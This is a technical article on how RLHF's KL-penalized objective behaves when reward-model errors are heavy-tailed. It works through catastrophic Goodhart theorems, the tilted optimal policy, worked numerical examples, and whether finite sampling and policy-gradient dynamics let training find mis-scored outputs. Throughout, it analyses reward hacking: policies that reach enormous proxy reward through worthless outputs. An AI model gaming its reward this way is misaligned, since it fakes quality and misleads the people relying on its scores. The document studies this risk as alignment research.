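# The gap between KL-optimal policies and the policies RLHF actually trains, when reward errors are heavy-tailed

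## What the exact optimum looks like when reward errors are heavy-tailed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Then they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages after pretraining.

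A reward model is a learned approximation, so it scores some answers too high and others too low. Optimizing hard against it tends to exploit these errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The standard safeguard is a penalty on how far the model being trained moves from where it began. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safeguard can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. In that case, there are models that get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty but are no better than the starting model, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

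Their theorems are about ideal mathematical objects. A training run takes a finite number of noisy steps on answers the model happens to produce, and may end somewhere else. To judge how far its result is from the ideal object, one needs to know exactly what that object is, and the literature is easy to misread on this point.

A language model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base model is the policy before reinforcement learning. Each response has a true utility V, the quality people want, and a proxy reward U, the score used in training. The difference is the error X, so U = V + X.

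Most RLHF training uses policy-gradient methods, which sample responses from the current policy and raise or lower their probability according to their scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also limits how far one update can shift those probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that scores several responses to the same prompt relative to one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this removes the need for a separate network to predict the expected score.

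### The objective and its exact solution

Write b(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a response y, and q for any other policy. RLHF tries to maximize

J(q) = E_q[U] − β·KL(q‖b),

where E_q[U] is the average proxy reward of responses drawn from q. The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(q‖b) = Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/b(y)].

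The KL divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts per nat of divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some recent work drops this penalty. The objective then does not depend on the base model, and any policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal.

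KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in each response's probability over the responses that q produces. Suppose a policy makes some class of responses ten million times likelier, but still produces them only 1% of the time. The natural logarithm of ten million is about 16, so these responses add about 0.16 nats to the KL divergence. A policy can therefore greatly increase the probability of an event that remains rare while adding little KL divergence, and the heavy-tail theorems depend on this.

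For β above zero the objective has a closed-form solution, the tilted policy:

g(y) = b(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ b(y)·exp(U(y)/β).

The exact optimum multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Physicists call this a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. Todorov and Kappen derived it in control theory in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

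A few lines of algebra show why this policy is the optimum. The definition gives log g(y) = log b(y) + U(y)/β − log Z. Substituting that into the KL divergence from q to g yields

KL(q‖g) = KL(q‖b) − E_q[U]/β + log Z.

The first two terms on the right are −J(q)/β, so

J(q) = β·[log Z − KL(q‖g)].

Only the last term depends on q. It reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals g, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer and its value is β·log Z. Any other policy falls short by exactly β·KL(q‖g), which is the optimality gap. Dymetman also concludes that within a restricted family of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, the policy with the highest J is the one with the smallest KL divergence to g. Maximizing penalized reward is therefore the same problem as imitating a fixed target, and KL(q‖g) measures how far any trained model is from that target.

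All of this requires Z to be finite, a condition that fails with heavy tails. Dymetman's proof of the formula assumes that the reward has an upper bound, while *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) directly assumes that Z is finite.

### Heavy and light tails

The reward U of a response sampled from the base model is a random variable. Its tail is the probability Pr(U > t) as t grows. The distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(at)·Pr(U > t) goes to infinity for any a > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. A normal distribution is light-tailed, since its tail falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). A power law such as Pr(U > t) = t^(−3) is heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal.

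*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these cases on one scale by considering tails bounded by a multiple of exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K is a constant. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, a θ of 1 corresponds to exponential tails, and values between 0 and 1 allow heavy tails. Power-law tails are heavier still and fall outside this scale.

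### How a policy can gain a great deal for almost no KL

The main theorem of Kwa and colleagues is about distributions of numbers and does not yet involve a language model. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε.

The proof constructs the new distribution from the original one, with scores shifted so that the original mean is zero. For a desired gain c and a threshold t larger than c, it raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t by multiplying their probabilities by the same factor. It then scales down the probabilities of scores below t by a common factor so that the total is still 1.

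A share c/t of the outputs now scores more than t, so these outputs contribute more than c to the average. The original distribution already had a little probability above t, but if its mean is finite, the correction for this vanishes as t grows. In the limit, the average therefore rises by at least c.

The KL divergence comes almost entirely from the part above t, and it is at most about (c/t)·log[1/Pr(U > t)]. With a heavy tail, for every positive a, log[1/Pr(U > t)] falls below a·t once t is large enough, so the KL divergence eventually falls below a·c. It therefore goes to zero as t grows. Since c was arbitrary, any gain is possible with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

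The table applies the construction to the power law Pr(U > t) = t^(−3) with a gain of c = 10. It counts every output above the threshold t as scoring exactly t, which understates the gain. For comparison, the last column shows the most that the mean of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation 1 can rise for the same KL.

| Threshold t | Base probability of a score above t | Share of outputs moved there | KL cost in nats | Most a normal quantity can gain |
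|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The same method fails with an exponential tail e^(−t). The logarithm is then t, so the KL divergence approaches c, and a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats wherever the threshold is set. With a normal tail, the logarithm is about t²/2, and the KL divergence increases with the threshold.

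To extend the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues treat text generation as a decision process in which each action appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished string. They then multiply the probability of each string by a factor that depends only on its score. Any distribution over strings corresponds to some rule for choosing the next token, so a policy with these properties exists. The theorem does not establish whether a given network could represent that policy.

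A companion theorem shows that a policy with small KL divergence from the base model can barely change the average of any quantity that is light-tailed under that model. Together, the two results imply that when true utility V is light-tailed and the errors X make the reward U heavy-tailed, reward goes to infinity while KL goes to zero, and V ends no higher on average than in the base model. The argument requires V to be light-tailed but assumes nothing about how V and X are related.

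This happens because of the logarithm in the KL divergence, and other penalties behave differently. Zhang and colleagues study the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio and so penalizes extreme ratios more than KL does. The policy in the table's second row has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 11.5. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the reward gain for every tail on their scale, including the heavy ones.

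### What light tails guarantee, and the independence assumption

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the reward has light tails, no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then no policy can raise its average reward by more than √(2σ²·KL), however it is trained. The last column of the table comes from this formula.

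A limit on reward is not yet a promise of quality. Kwa and colleagues supply one under stronger assumptions. If X and V are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and V has no upper bound, then the true utility of the exact optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. Intuitively, once extreme errors are as scarce as extreme quality, a very high score is partly the product of high quality, and selecting for the score selects for both. (Their definition of light-tailed admits exponential tails, for which Z becomes infinite at small β. An e^(−t) tail has no optimum at any β of 1 or less, so the limit makes sense only for tails thinner than every exponential.)

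They also check that the difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error isn't specific to KL divergence. They replace the KL penalty with a cruder model of optimization, keeping only responses that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If errors are independent and the tails meet slightly stronger conditions, average utility again returns to its starting value under heavy-tailed error and grows without bound under light-tailed error.

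The reassuring half of the result assumes that the error is independent of true quality, V, and Kwa and colleagues say that this seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which unbiased, light-tailed error still ruins the outcome. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost only from middling responses with large errors, and raising the score threshold never lifts average V beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Either value supports the conclusion.) They suggest that dependence is the likely reason Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality fell under heavy optimization, even though open reward models look light-tailed.

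The effect of dependence between quality and error varies with its form. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the threshold model without assuming that the two are independent. If quality and error are jointly normal and quality has the larger variance, quality keeps rising with the score whatever the correlation. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs and quality falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished useless over-optimization from harmful over-optimization and tied the difference to the tail of the error. Heavy tails can therefore produce a worse outcome than catastrophic Goodhart, where V stays at the base model's level.

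### A bad policy exists, but is it the optimum?

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for heavy-tailed rewards, a policy exists with low KL, enormous reward and no gain in quality. It does not follow that the exact optimum of the penalized objective is bad, or that training ends in a bad policy. People discussing these theorems tend to conflate these three claims.

In the setting where the theorem strictly holds, the reward is unbounded and heavy-tailed, and the objective has no maximum. The normalizing constant Z is the average of an exponential of the reward, and the reward distribution's tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so Z is infinite for every β and the tilted policy does not exist. For any policy, one can construct another that scores higher. The optimality gap is therefore undefined, and the claim that the optimum is bad does not apply because there is no optimum.

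Real language models avoid this. They have a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, so there are finitely many strings, and one of them has the highest score. Z is therefore finite and the tilted policy always exists. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) work in this setting in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Strictly speaking, no reward on a finite set is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range that occurs. But the threshold can no longer go to infinity, so whether the optimum is bad depends on how high the mis-scored outputs score, how rare they are, and how large β is.

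Suppose a class of worthless outputs has a total base probability of 10^−9 and a reward of 1,000, matching the power law t^(−3) at t = 1,000. Ordinary outputs have normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tilted policy multiplies the weight of the worthless class by exp(1,000/β), while the total weight of the ordinary outputs hardly changes for large β. The two classes become about equally likely when exp(1,000/β) equals 10^9, which happens at β = 1,000/ln(10^9), or about 48. Dandapanthula and colleagues derive the same switching condition for a stylized model with one good output and a set of rare, overrated ones.

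The optimum switches abruptly as β falls, producing the worthless class 1.7% of the time at β = 60 and 98.6% of the time at β = 40. A penalty strong enough to prevent this switch also prevents nearly all useful learning, since at β = 48 ordinary outputs can improve by at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

The usual checks on a reward model would not reveal the problem, because the mean squared error due to this class is 0.001 when averaged over the base model's outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues likewise observe that, in their model, the reward looks well calibrated on base-model samples although optimizing it hard is dangerous.

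More generally, a class of outputs with reward R and base probability p gets most of the optimal policy's probability once β falls below roughly R/ln(1/p). For a normal tail, this ratio shrinks as R increases, so more extreme outputs matter only at smaller β. For the power law, the ratio grows with R, and outputs that score a million, with base probability 10^−18, would dominate at a β of about 24,000. With heavy tails, the rarest and most extreme outputs therefore dominate the exact optimum, and how bad that optimum is depends on the highest scores that exist. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by another route, finding that errors among the highest-reward responses have by far the largest effect on how much real quality a policy gains per nat.

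The low-KL policies of the existence theorem are also quite different from this optimum. In the example, a policy that produces the worthless class 1% of the time increases reward by 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With a normally distributed reward, the same divergence would allow an increase of about 0.55. At β = 10, this policy has an objective value of about 8.5. The exact optimum at the same β produces almost entirely worthless outputs. It is about 20.7 nats from the base model, with a reward of nearly 1,000 and an objective value of about 793.

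When the optimum is bad, a good model can have a large optimality gap, and a small gap would be alarming. In the same example at β = 10, a policy that ignores the worthless class and optimizes over ordinary outputs reaches an objective value of 0.05, while the base model reaches essentially zero. Both fall short of the optimum by about 793.

It is uncertain whether current reward models have tails like these. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open models, and they also used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text, and a separate search for high-scoring strings found none that would make the low-KL trick work. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts,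 and they created heavy tails artificially for one set of experiments. However, a sample of 16,000 responses gives almost no information about outputs with a base probability of 10^−9, so these checks describe the body of the distribution better than its far end. In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues used token-level adversarial attacks, and the heavy-tailed rewards came from weaknesses in the reward model itself. Kwa and colleagues expect heavy tails to be more of a concern for future sources of reward, because many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

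### What the authors expect of training

Kwa and colleagues write that their low-KL policies are "just one family of high-performing policies", and that the result of maximizing the penalized objective depends on the dynamics of training. KL could go to zero, resulting in catastrophic Goodhart, but they think it more likely that reward and KL both grow, which could allow V to grow too. The worked example is consistent with reward and KL both growing, since its exact optimum has high reward and high KL. It also shows that growth in both is not evidence of a better policy, because a large KL removes the limit on V without creating any incentive to raise it.

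They still expect trouble in some situations. One is when trainers maximize a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid, minus the KL penalty. Once the function saturates, only lowering KL can improve the objective further, and near-optimal policies return to the base model's quality while keeping their inflated score.

Another is a cap on KL, or a penalty that trainers adjust to hold KL near a target, as some early RLHF work did. A finite cap limits V, because V is light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think V would probably end near the base model's level. They argue from a toy model with three parameters: the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of reward hacking (responses with very large error), and the severity of the hacking. With KL at its cap, more severe hacking requires lower quality or less frequent hacking.

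In the power-law example, suppose the policy hacks 1% of the time with outputs that score 1,000, and has raised ordinary quality by half a standard deviation. Using a little more KL to make the hacks score higher gains about 333 reward per nat. Freeing that KL by hacking less often loses about 62 reward per nat, while freeing it by lowering ordinary quality loses only about 2. An optimizer that can adjust all three will therefore lower quality first.

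Severity goes up only if the optimizer can find outputs with still larger errors, and the calculation assumes that it always can. But policy-gradient training learns from the responses it samples, and a run may never sample a response from a class with base probability 10^−9. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term cannot be the whole explanation for RLHF's success with imperfect rewards. RLHF may also succeed partly because the errors are lighter-tailed than the theorems require, and partly because the optimizer doesn't find the outputs with the largest errors.

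## What a finite number of samples lets training find

Whether training finds the outputs with the largest errors is partly a matter of counting. For a policy q, the gradient that training estimates from its samples is

∇E_q[U] = Σ q(y)·A(y)·∇log q(y),

where the advantage A(y) is the score of y minus the policy's average score. Each response enters the sum with weight q(y), the probability that the policy produces it, so a class of outputs with total probability p enters with weight p. A run that draws N independent samples from a fixed policy misses the class entirely with probability (1−p)^N, and then the class contributes nothing to any update.

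Training also slightly changes the probabilities of outputs that were not sampled, because probabilities must sum to one. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for a single token choice. When the model samples a token with probability q and advantage A, that token's logit (the number the network gives it before conversion to a probability) changes in proportion to (1−q)·A. The logit of every other token v changes in proportion to −q(v)·A, where q(v) is that token's probability. A sample with negative advantage therefore raises the logits of the alternatives, but each only in proportion to the probability it already had, so the logit of a token with probability 10^−9 barely rises.

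### A million samples

This illustrative calculation, which does not come from any published paper, uses the earlier class of worthless outputs with base probability 10^−9 and a score of 1,000. A million samples from the base model include one of these outputs with a probability of about 0.001. An even chance of finding one takes about 700 million samples.

Suppose the errors follow the power law Pr(U > t) = t^(−3) with no upper limit. The largest score among a million samples then has a median of about 113 and lies between about 70 and 270 in nine runs out of ten. Those samples can provide evidence that outputs scoring around 100 exist, but not about outputs scoring 1,000. The table compares the exact optimum of the earlier example with the policy that would be best if the only known high-scoring class scored 100 and had base probability 10^−6. Ordinary outputs score as before.

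| | Class scoring 1,000, base probability 10^−9 | Class scoring 100, base probability 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| KL cost of raising average reward by 10 | 0.15 nats | 1.06 nats |
| β at which the class takes half the optimal policy | 48 | 7.2 |
| Share of the class in the optimum at β = 10 | almost 100% | 2.1% |
| Average reward of that optimum | almost 1,000 | 2.2 |
| KL divergence of that optimum | 20.7 nats | 0.20 nats |

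At β = 10, the exact optimum is worthless, but the best policy that training can find from a million samples still produces mostly ordinary outputs. At β = 5, the class scoring 100 makes up 99.8% of the best policy it can find. Finite sampling limits the size of the error that training can exploit and lowers the β at which exploiting it becomes optimal. It doesn't rule out the failure, because worthless outputs are equally bad whether they score 100 or 1,000 standard deviations above normal.

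The effective number of samples also depends on whether prompts share the same reward errors. A million samples might be 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. If the mis-scored outputs on each prompt are unrelated to those on the others, the largest error on a typical prompt is about 5, and finding one doesn't help on other prompts. If the same trick works on every prompt, all million samples count toward finding it.

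### Climbing in stages

Each update in a training run changes the policy, and the next batch of samples comes from the updated policy. Training can therefore reach outputs that it would never have found by sampling the base model.

Under the t^(−3) tail, one base-model output in a thousand scores above 10. Of those, one in a thousand scores above 100, and of those, one in a thousand scores above 1,000, for an overall probability of 10^−9. Suppose that after a few sampled outputs score above 10, training moves nearly all the policy's probability to the whole region above 10, keeping the relative frequencies within that region. Then one new sample in a thousand scores above 100. If training does the same for the region above 100, one new sample in a thousand scores above 1,000. About 4,000 samples per stage, or 12,000 altogether, give a 95% chance of reaching a score above 1,000. Sampling directly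 from the base model would take about three billion for the same chance. Engineers use a similar method, called splitting, to estimate the probability of very rare failures. They simulate until some runs get part of the way to failure, then start many new runs from those points.

The climb depends on generalization. A policy that learned only to repeat the strings it had seen would gain nothing from the first stage, because its other outputs would still come from the base distribution and would score above 100 as rarely as before. It would also lose the low KL divergence that the heavy-tail theorems rely on. The divergence is low when the policy raises the probability of a whole region of outputs, with a total base probability of, say, 10^−6. A single 200-token response might have a base probability of around e^(−200), assuming one nat of uncertainty per token. Producing that response 10%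 of the time gives a KL divergence of about 19.7 nats, compared with 1.06 nats for producing outputs from the whole region above 100 equally often.

Neural networks do neither of these things exactly. They share parameters across outputs, so reinforcing one response changes the probability of similar ones, but the similar ones don't necessarily have larger errors. If a reward model overvalues flattery, and more flattery scores higher, then reinforcing outputs above 10 leads training toward those above 100. If its largest errors are on isolated strings with unremarkable neighbors, no gradual increase in reward leads training toward them.

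The KL penalty slows the policy's progress toward higher scores even when it cannot protect the exact optimum from reward errors. The next table assumes that the policy generalizes perfectly within the score levels already sampled, and that between stages it moves to the optimum of the penalized objective for those scores. The last column gives the expected number of samples before the first output that scores above 1,000.

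| β | Worthless share of the exact optimum | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.6% | about 83 million |
| 10 | almost 100% | about 420,000 |
| 1 | almost 100% | about 3,000 |

At β = 40 the exact optimum is already a bad policy, but a training run of a million samples would probably never reach it. The early stages on the way there add too little reward to offset the KL penalty, so the policy hardly moves toward them and rarely samples anything from the later stages. At β = 10 a run of the same size would probably reach the optimum. A penalty too weak to make the optimum safe can therefore still keep training from reaching it, but only within a certain range of β and only if the reference policy stays fixed.

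Some training recipes, reportedly including DeepSeek's and a method called ProRL, periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the most recent policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice. Each round can use a strong penalty and improve the policy only locally, and the paper proves that successive rounds still reach the global optimum for a class of policies with fixed features and a trainable final layer. The paper assumes bounded rewards and is meant to help training reach good answers, but the mathematics applies equally to answers that the reward scores wrongly. The formula for the tilted policy implies that solving the penalized problem k times, with a reset after each round, gives the same policy as solving it once with β/k. Ten rounds at β = 10 are therefore equivalent to one at β = 1, which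 removes most of the delay in the table.

### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves how the difficulty of finding an output depends on the base model. It uses a simplified, linear autoregressive language model that writes a response of L tokens, each from a vocabulary of k. The probability of the next token is proportional to exp(⟨w, φ⟩), where φ is a fixed list of features describing the prompt, the tokens so far and the candidate token, and w is the vector of weights that training adjusts. Training w is like training only the last layer of a transformer.

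Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0. The main assumption, a margin condition, is that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any alternative whenever the tokens before it are correct. A perfect solution therefore exists, and γ measures how clearly it separates correct tokens from incorrect ones.

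Let α be the probability that the base model gives to the correct response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that a variant of policy gradient can bring the expected error down to ε with a number of reward queries (responses scored) of about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²,

up to logarithmic factors. The 1/α is the price of discovery. It is the expected number of samples from the base model before the first correct one, so it agrees with the counting argument, and the theorem adds that learning from the discovery costs little more than making it. The algorithm isn't quite the standard one. When the current policy fails on a prompt, it draws further attempts from an even mixture of the base model and uniformly random text, until one succeeds or it reaches a limit.

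The barrier appears when α is tiny. If the base model does no better than random text on a prompt, α is about k^(−L), and the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the response. For a set of prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile q as the value that α does not exceed on a fraction ε of the prompts. Getting the overall error below ε takes roughly 1/(qγ²) queries. They also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that for some problems no learner with the same base model and the same kind of reward can do much better, so a better optimizer would not remove the barrier in general.

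More frequent feedback would make discovery easier. If the reward arrives after every token and shows whether the response is correct so far, the learner can find the first token, keep it and search for the second. In the worst case, the number of queries needed for discovery then falls from about k^L/γ² to about L·k/γ². For a response of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, that is a drop from about 10^193 to about 4,000, before dividing by γ². The base model only has to give a reasonable probability to each correct token in turn, which is a far weaker requirement than giving a reasonable probability to the whole response.

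They tested this on an artificial task of that size, with prompts clustered around 32 points. After initial training, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12 on four of the 32. Ordinary policy gradient, rewarded only for complete correct responses, ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples and never improved on any of the four. Rewarding each token raised the average across the four. At a probability of 10^−12, about four million samples have less than one chance in 200,000 of including a success, so the run could only have improved these cases by generalizing from the others. The task limits such generalization because the clusters point in nearly unrelated directions and share only the rules linking one token to the next.

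Their evidence from a real model is weaker. They compare Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems and find that both fail every attempt on some of them. But they make only 64 attempts per problem, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all 64 more than half the time. Zero successes is therefore compatible with a success probability many orders of magnitude above 10^−9.

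The theorem has a single correct response, but when the target is a mis-scored output, an enormous number of strings may qualify. The relevant α is then the base probability of the whole mis-scored region, if the policy can generalize across it. A reward model's scores are also graded, so a response with a small scoring error gets a slightly higher reward, which can guide the policy toward larger errors. A 0-or-1 reward gives no such guidance because a near miss earns the same as nonsense. Graded errors that grow along a connected path therefore help the search in much the same way as rewards for each token. For example, three searches of a thousand samples each can replace one search of a billion.

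With a 0-or-1 reward and no successes, the basic algorithm receives no gradient, so the policy doesn't change. With a reward model, scores differ within every batch, so the policy moves toward the ordinary outputs that score best, whether or not they are near the mis-scored region. The lower bound covers the worst case, in which the base model and the features contain no information about where the answer is. A reward model's errors come from training on human preferences and probably have more structure. The lower bound is therefore most relevant to isolated errors and much less relevant to errors that grow gradually. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave noisy and non-separable responses as an open problem.

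### Coverage and the cost of exploring

According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's summary, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also shows that computationally efficient exploration requires some form of coverage, meaning that the base model must already give enough probability to good responses.

The usual empirical measure of coverage is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that trained models beat their base models when k is small, but that base models often catch up when k is large. This would make sense if training mostly made existing behavior more frequent. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that, with 256 attempts, a 1.7-billion-parameter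 model solved 51.2% of problems before training and 48.3% after training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 63.3% to 64.2%. However, more than a fifth of the larger base model's responses ran past the length limit, against 1.2% after training, so its score partly depended on how short its responses were. *Primitives and Paths* also warns against equating pass@k with what a model can produce. Even 256 attempts provide no information about outputs with probability 10^−9.

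Trainers can improve coverage with extra work. PPO and GRPO do not explicitly reward exploration, so *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of responses on their average reward multiplied by the diversity of their strategies. An unsuccessful response can then receive a positive advantage if it tries something new. This raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematical reasoning tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead show the model which criteria its failed answer missed and ask for a revision. On 500 health questions, this found passing answers more often than the same number of random attempts, while a search that branched at the model's most uncertain tokens did worse than random sampling.

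Both methods are designed to find high scores that ordinary sampling would miss, but neither distinguishes high scores due to quality from those due to error. This matters little with an accurate checker, but with a reward model whose errors are heavy-tailed, better exploration would bring training closer to the policies that the theorems describe.

### Slow progress with exact gradients

Finite sampling is one obstacle to finding the worthless class, and a small gradient is another. Suppose training follows the exact gradient with no KL penalty, and one parameter controls the log-odds of the worthless class. The gradient for that parameter is p·(1−p)·R, or about 10^−6 when p is 10^−9 and R is 1,000. A parameter that moves probability from the worse half of ordinary outputs to the better half has a gradient of about 0.4, which is 400,000 times larger.

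At first the class hardly grows. Its probability reaches one half after a time of roughly 1/(p·R), measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. Under the t^(−3) tail this time is t², so the region above 10 takes about 100 units of time, the region above 100 takes 10,000 and the region above 1,000 takes a million. For any reward with a finite mean, t·Pr(U > t) goes to zero, so the delay keeps growing with t. The most extreme outputs have the least influence on the first training steps, even though they dominate the exact optimum.

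Delays can be much worse in decision problems with many successive states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct such problems in which exact policy gradient needs a number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with how far ahead the rewards matter, even from a favorable starting point. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, because RLHF usually treats a complete response as one action with one reward.

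Huang and colleagues prove a result that fits this setting better. They construct a problem with one prompt, rewards between 0 and 1, and a base model that gives the best responses a total probability of at least one sixth. Each response has its own adjustable logit, and the gradients are exact. Average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best responses first falls to an exponentially small value, a drop they call coverage collapse. Recovering takes a number of steps exponential in one over the square root of the allowed final error.

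Average reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer. Suppose a policy samples the best response, which scores 1, with probability 1/6, a second response scoring 0.95 with probability 4/6, and a third scoring 0 with probability 1/6. The average score is 0.8. Each logit moves by the response's probability times its advantage (its score minus the average), so the best response's logit rises by 0.033 and the second's by 0.1. The second response's logit rises more because the policy samples it four times as often, even though its advantage is smaller. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best response is less likely than before.

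A KL penalty doesn't prevent this in their construction, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal final policy also lets the policy drift away from the best responses during training. This drift is a defect of policy gradient when the highest-scoring responses are good, but it protects against reward errors when those responses are worthless. A run that improves ordinary answers may make the mis-scored responses even rarer than they were in the base model. This protection is unreliable because it depends on responses not sharing parameters, and a network that generalizes from moderate errors to large ones could make the mis-scored responses more common.

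Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses to that prompt. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs. If nearly all likely responses score the same, the gradient is close to zero, even when much better responses exist. A similar bound holds for PPO.

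Using GPT-2 and T5, they found many such prompts in three of seven text-generation datasets, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the randomness of the policy didn't solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training on example answers helped. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on just 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Supervised examples raise the probability of outputs that the model would not have sampled itself.

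This theorem gives little information about the worthless class. If all ordinary outputs score 0 and the rewards are divided by 1,000 to bring them into the required range, the standard deviation is about 3×10^−5, and its two-thirds power is 10^−3. On the original scale, the bound on the gradient is about 1 times the constant, while the actual gradient on the class's log-odds is 10^−6. The theorem limits gradients when rewards are bounded and vary little, but with heavy tails, a very rare output can noticeably affect the standard deviation while barely affecting the gradient.

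*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the bound on the gradient into a bound on time. For bounded rewards and exact gradients, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the standard deviation tenfold therefore multiplies this minimum time by about 4.6. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the proxy, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward sometimes produced better models than the true reward, because its rewards for likely responses differed more. The same reward model can also give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal rewards to another's. Testing a reward model's errors on a fixed set of outputs therefore doesn't show which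 of those errors a particular policy will learn from.

With a finite sample, a small gradient can become exactly zero. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. When all the samples for a prompt choose the same action and earn the same reward, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, even if every sample is wrong. The model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 or 0.549 afterward, depending on the reward, and these changes were no larger than the differences between repeated runs. More varied samples and longer training raised the effective gradient by an estimated five to ten times, but performance stayed at the same level.

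### Does training seek the maximum of its reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* draws a broad conclusion from the same mechanism. Turner argues that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. On this view, reward does not give the trained system a goal of obtaining reward, and it should not be read as a statement of which outcomes are best.

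Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the reward-maximizing policy require a kind of exploration that real systems never carry out. One of the essay's examples is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state. If taking a drug on the other side of the world brings an enormous reward, the algorithm eventually propagates that value back to the agent's present location, and the agent goes there. But a person who never tries the drug never has the habit reinforced. Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that accompanies reward during training. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a red object, training cannot distinguish seeking reward from seeking red objects.

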